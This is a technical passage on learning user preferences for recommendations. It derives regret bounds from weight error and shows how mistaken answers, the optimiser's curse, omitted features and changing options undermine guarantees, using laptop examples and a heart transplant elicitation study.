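Let w\* be the true weights and ŵ the learned ones, and let e be the distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Let R be the greatest length of any feature vector (the F of the Choice Perceptron's regret limit). The program recommends ŷ, the best configuration under ŵ, while y\* is the best under w\*. The regret then splits into three parts:

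regret = [u(y\*; w\*) − u(y\*; ŵ)] + [u(y\*; ŵ) − u(ŷ; ŵ)] + [u(ŷ; ŵ) − u(ŷ; w\*)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the program underrates the best configuration. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most R × e. The last bracket is the amount by which the program overrates its own recommendation, which is also at most R × e. The middle bracket can't be positive, because ŷ has the highest estimated utility. Therefore

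regret ≤ 2Re.

The other errors fit into the same sum. If the solver stops at a configuration g points below the best one under the estimate, the middle bracket can be as large as g. If features the program lacks add between 0 and h points to a configuration's utility, they can raise the regret by at most h. The regret is therefore at most 2Re + g + h. Solvers usually report an upper limit on g when they stop, but the answers alone don't determine h.

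For the laptop, R is √2, because no laptop has more than two extras. The table shows what happens under three sets of learned weights when the true weights are 5, 3 and 4:

| Learned weights (M, S, L) | Error e | Limit 2Re | Recommendation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 10 | 8.4 | 23.7 | ML | 0 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.7 | 4.9 | MS | 1 |
| 5, 3.6, 3.4 | 0.85 | 2.4 | MS | 1 |

The error in the first row is by far the largest, but it doesn't change the recommendation because the screen still has the lowest weight of the extras. Multiplying all the true weights by ten would also make e huge and leave the recommendation the same, so the limit is only informative if both sets of weights are on the same scale. In the last row, two errors of 0.6 are enough to change the recommendation.

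A small error in one weight can change the recommendation only to an option with nearly the same true utility. If the screen were worth 3.99 points and the light body 4, an error of 0.01 could change the recommendation from ML to MS, but the user would lose only 0.01 points. But small errors in many weights can add up. With 100 yes-or-no features, two configurations can differ in all of them, so an error of 0.05 in every weight can make the user lose 5 points.

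*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which studies AI systems that optimise an imperfect measure of human values, shows that wrong trade-offs can lead to the worst feasible choice. In one of its examples, the feasible region is a rhombus and the measure includes every attribute that matters, but it trades them off wrongly, so its optimum is the corner where the true value is lowest. How bad that choice is depends on how much the feasible options differ. If e is small, the limit of 2Re applies to this corner too.

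### A reported regret of zero

The limit assumes that e is known. Minimax regret is only as reliable as the user's answers, even though computing the worst case from them seems to avoid the need to know e.

The laptop program starts with ranges of 4 to 6 for M, 1 to 5 for S and 2 to 5 for L. Asked to choose between ML and MS, the user this time picks MS by mistake. The program adds the constraint w_S ≥ w_L and now recommends MS. SL is the remaining alternative that could beat MS by the most, so the next question is "MS or SL?". The user correctly picks MS, which implies w_M ≥ w_L. MS is then at least as good as any other laptop under all the weights that fit both answers. The program therefore reports a worst-case regret of 0 and stops, although the user's true loss is 1 point.

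Nothing in the answers reveals the mistake, because they don't contradict each other. If her mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model with α = 1, the conversation can go four ways:

| First answer | Second answer | Chance | Recommendation | Reported regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML over MS | ML over SL | 64% | ML | 0 | 0 |
| ML over MS | SL over ML | 9% | SL | 0 | 2 |
| MS over ML | MS over SL | 20% | MS | 0 | 1 |
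| MS over ML | SL over MS | 7% | SL | 0 | 2 |

The program guarantees the best laptop every time and is wrong in 36% of cases. Her average loss is about half a point.

### The optimiser's curse

Even without a guarantee, a program has an estimate of how good its recommendation is, but this estimate is usually too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this happens even if the program's estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The program is more likely to recommend an option if its estimate is too high, so the recommended option's true value is on average below its estimate. They call this shortfall *disappointment*.

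The program overrates its recommendation more when options combine many components. Suppose a computer has eight components with two equally good choices for each, and the program's estimate of every choice has an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 1. For each component, the program picks the choice with the higher estimate. The larger of two such errors averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the program overrates the chosen computer by an average of 8 × 0.56 ≈ 4.5 points. Its rating of a computer picked at random would be correct on average.

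If the program had estimated each of the 256 computers separately, with independent errors of the same total variance, it would overrate the winner by even more, about 8 points. An additive utility reduces this overrating because configurations that share components also share errors.

The user in this example has no regret, because every computer is equally good. Disappointment compares what she gets with what the program predicted, while regret compares it with the best she could have had. A user can also have regret without disappointment. If the program rates MS at 6 points and ML at 5, when they are really worth 8 and 9, it recommends MS, and the user gets 2 points more than predicted but has a regret of 1.

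Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for a simulation with three options whose true values are equally spaced. The last column follows from the same set-up, with errors of variance 1:

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

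Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good and the choice doesn't matter. Regret is low both when the options are nearly tied and when the best one is obvious. (The original paper put disappointment at 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure.)

Someone who only wants the best laptop in the shop may not care about the predicted score. The score matters when she uses it to decide whether to buy at all, or when a program stops asking questions because its recommendation already looks good enough.

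### The feature nobody asked about

Suppose the shop adds a fourth extra, a quiet fan (Q), but a laptop can still have only two extras. The fan is worth 6 points to the user, more than any other extra. The program has no feature for noise and never asks about it.

| Laptop | Utility according to the program | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| ML | 9 | 9 |
| L and Q | 4 | 10 |
| M and Q | 5 | 11 |

Although the program has learned the other three weights perfectly, it recommends ML, and the user loses 2 of a possible 11 points. She would have been better off with the shop's standard model if it had a light body and a quiet fan. The more accurately the program estimates how much she likes memory, the more firmly it chooses another feature over the fan.

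If a program's estimate of what a buyer wants leaves out her preference for a quiet fan, more comparisons between laptops that look good under that estimate won't correct it. Both laptops will have extras already counted in the estimate and neither will have a quiet fan, so all her answers will agree with the estimate. Letting her modify the program's proposal has a better chance of revealing the preference, because she can add the fan herself.

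*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version for attributes that compete for the same resources. Suppose the measure being maximised omits some attributes and always increases with the others. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Real products are less extreme, since a computer's parts come in fixed combinations and some features improve together. Omitting an interaction between attributes can do similar damage. If a program's model of a customer leaves out her wish for a matching jacket and trousers, the program will break up a matching outfit whenever separate garments score slightly higher.

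### Reusing weights: heart transplants

A guarantee can also fail because the feasible set changes. Suppose the laptop user answers both questions correctly, so ML has a worst-case regret of 0. The shop then changes its parts so that large memory takes up both places. The choice is now between M alone and SL, which the program has never compared. Given its ranges and the user's answers, SL could be 3 points worse than M or 5 points better. Recommending SL therefore gives the smallest worst-case regret, which is now 3 points.

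If the program had known the weights to within e = 0.5, it could have guaranteed a regret of at most 2 × √2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4 points under either rule. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* makes this point about transplant policy, where the results a policy can achieve change with the donors, the patients and medical practice. Accurate weights still apply after such changes, but a low regret for today's policies may not carry over to future ones.

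The researchers therefore ask about hypothetical results for the whole transplant system, with feature vectors of length 1. On this set, regret equals half the squared distance between the learned and true weights, if both weight vectors also have length 1. An error of 0.05 causes a regret of at most 0.00125 points, far below the general limit of 0.1, because outcomes close to the best one are almost as good. Conversely, whereas a regret of 0 among a few laptops doesn't prove that the weights are accurate, a tiny worst-case regret on this set does.

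The method's first phase, which cuts the region of possible weights, works quickly in practice, but it can stall, and no formula limits how many questions it needs. The second phase, which eliminates candidates, supplies the guarantee. With d features and a target error of ε, the expected number of questions grows no faster than

d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε)),

plus the 30 or fewer from the first phase. For six features and ε = 0.05, this expression is about 900 before any constant factor, so it says little about the 40 questions that participants answered on average. Without an assumption such as linear utility, even this would be out of reach. The researchers prove that if people may value outcomes in any way at all, as long as more of a feature is never worse, finding the best outcome for two people can take exponentially many comparisons.

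The guarantee on the weights requires error-free answers. The program often eliminates a candidate by combining earlier answers, for example by adding twice one inequality to three times another. If each answer may be off by δ, that combination may be off by 5δ. The researchers limit the sum of the multipliers to 4, which keeps the added error below 4δ. The program may then eliminate fewer candidates, and the limit on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed. In simulations with the largest answer errors, the learned weights were up to about 0.35 from the true ones, seven times the target.

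The 26 participants' answers also suggest that the guarantee didn't fully hold for them. If their answers had been error-free and their utilities linear, weights within 0.05 of the truth could have contradicted a stated preference by at most about 0.07. But the learned weights agreed with only 93.6% of the preferences participants expressed in the ten test questions, even with a tolerance of 0.1. The remaining disagreements must reflect mistakes or preferences that a weighted sum can't represent.

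Language models given participants' explanations of their answers predicted the test answers no better than the weights did. Among the 13 people who gave explanations, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers and the best language model 79.2%. The difference is about four answers, too few to show which is better.

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to maximise the result. Years of life gained received 37% of the total weight and survival on the waiting list 28%. They trained the policy on records from January to March 2019 and simulated it on the rest of that year:

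| | Current US policy | Most life years first | Learned weights | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

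The new policy did better than the current one on every measure except distance. But most of the gain in utility needed no elicitation, since always choosing the patient who would gain the most years already achieved 92%. The learned weights raised that by three percentage points and made the distribution fairer.

The 95% figure is also calculated with the learned weights. It shows that the optimisation worked well, but any error in the weights carries over into the figure. The weights came from people in academic communities, more than half of them with doctorates, and other groups might well choose differently. The participants also disagreed considerably among themselves, and the weight on patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

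### Comparing the remedies

Several remedies would have changed what the laptop program reported after the mistaken choice of MS over ML and the correct choice of MS over SL:

| Treatment of the answers | Recommendation | Reported loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict constraints | MS | at most 0 | 1 |
| Each answer may be off by 1 point | MS | at most 1 | 1 |
| One of the two answers may be wrong | ML | at most 3 | 0 |
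| Response model | MS | 0.23 on average | 1 |

If the program allows for each answer being off by a point, its guarantee is true, but the guaranteed regret is no longer zero. Allowing for one answer in two being wrong is so cautious that the worst-case regret returns to 3 points, its value before the first question. ML is the right recommendation here only because it was the best one at the start.

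The response model in the last row is Bradley–Terry with α = 1, and the program starts with two equally likely sets of weights, the true ones and (5, 4, 3). After the two answers, the program makes the same wrong recommendation as before, but the true weights still have a probability of 23%, so further answers can correct it. A response model like this is usually the best way to handle random mistakes, provided its error rate is about right.

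Repeating a question is simpler, and a program could do this to check the one answer its recommendation depends on. The question "L alone or S alone?" tests the same two weights as "ML or MS?" but shows different laptops. Repetition is less useful if the user misunderstands the question or consistently answers one type of question differently from another. Students also made too many errors in reporting their course preferences for a single check to catch.

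Smith and Winkler's remedy for disappointment is to shrink each estimate towards the typical value, with unreliable estimates shrinking more. Suppose laptops are typically worth 7 points, with a variance of 1. One laptop has an estimate of 9 with an error variance of 4, and another has an estimate of 8.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The first keeps a fifth of its distance from 7 and shrinks to 7.4, while the second keeps four fifths and shrinks to 8.2. The program now recommends the second laptop instead of the first.

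If all the estimates were equally unreliable, they would shrink in proportion and their order would stay the same. The recommendation would not change, so shrinking would remove the disappointment but leave the regret unchanged. Bayesian elicitation methods shrink estimates automatically because they average over all plausible weights, but some of the bias can remain if the assumed prior is wrong.

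The program can also show the user a shortlist and let her make the final choice. If she sees both MS and ML and picks the wrong one 27% of the time, her expected loss falls from 1 point to 0.27. The work of Viappiani and Boutilier implies that a good shortlist is also a good question to ask her next. Of these remedies, only a shortlist can help with a missing feature, and only if its options happen to differ in that feature. ML and MS both have the noisy fan, so choosing between them can't help a user who wants a quiet one. A shop could therefore add its standard model to the shortlist.

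### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. It is easy to explain, but the right number depends on the problem and the method. After 10 questions about Sudoku explanations, people still preferred the untrained default to what MACHOP had learned. Users may also decide for themselves when to stop. In the transplant study, 22 of the 48 people who started gave up early, so a program should have a reasonable recommendation ready at any time.

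A program can instead stop when its worst-case regret falls below a threshold, as Boutilier and colleagues propose. This works even if the solver runs out of time, because the solver still provides an upper limit on minimax regret. The threshold should be above zero, since in some problems no finite number of yes-or-no questions about single weights reduces regret to zero. The rule suits a buyer who needs a guarantee, but it also stopped the laptop program too early. Stopping when the weights are accurate enough, as in the transplant study, usually takes more questions than one purchase requires, but it makes sense when the same weights will be used for many decisions.

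The third rule compares the expected value of the next question with the effort of answering it. After a user has chosen ML over MS, asking "ML or SL?" raises expected utility by only about 0.003 points, so this rule would skip a question that the regret rule requires. Boutilier and colleagues also mention stopping when further improvement no longer justifies more interaction. The rule needs a sensible prior and an estimate of what the user's time is worth in points, and few shops have either.

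The program can also stop too early if it evaluates questions only one at a time. Suppose an ordinary laptop is worth 7 points to everyone. A heavy gaming laptop is worth 10 to someone who plays demanding games and always works at a desk, and nothing to anyone else. Half of all customers play such games, and half of both players and non-players always work at a desk. If a customer says only that she plays games, the gaming laptop has an expected utility of 5, so the ordinary one is still the best recommendation. The same is true if she says only that she always works at a desk. Each question alone therefore has an expected value of zero, and the program stops without asking either. Asking both would lead a quarter of customers to a laptop worth 3 points more to them, an average gain of 0.75 points.
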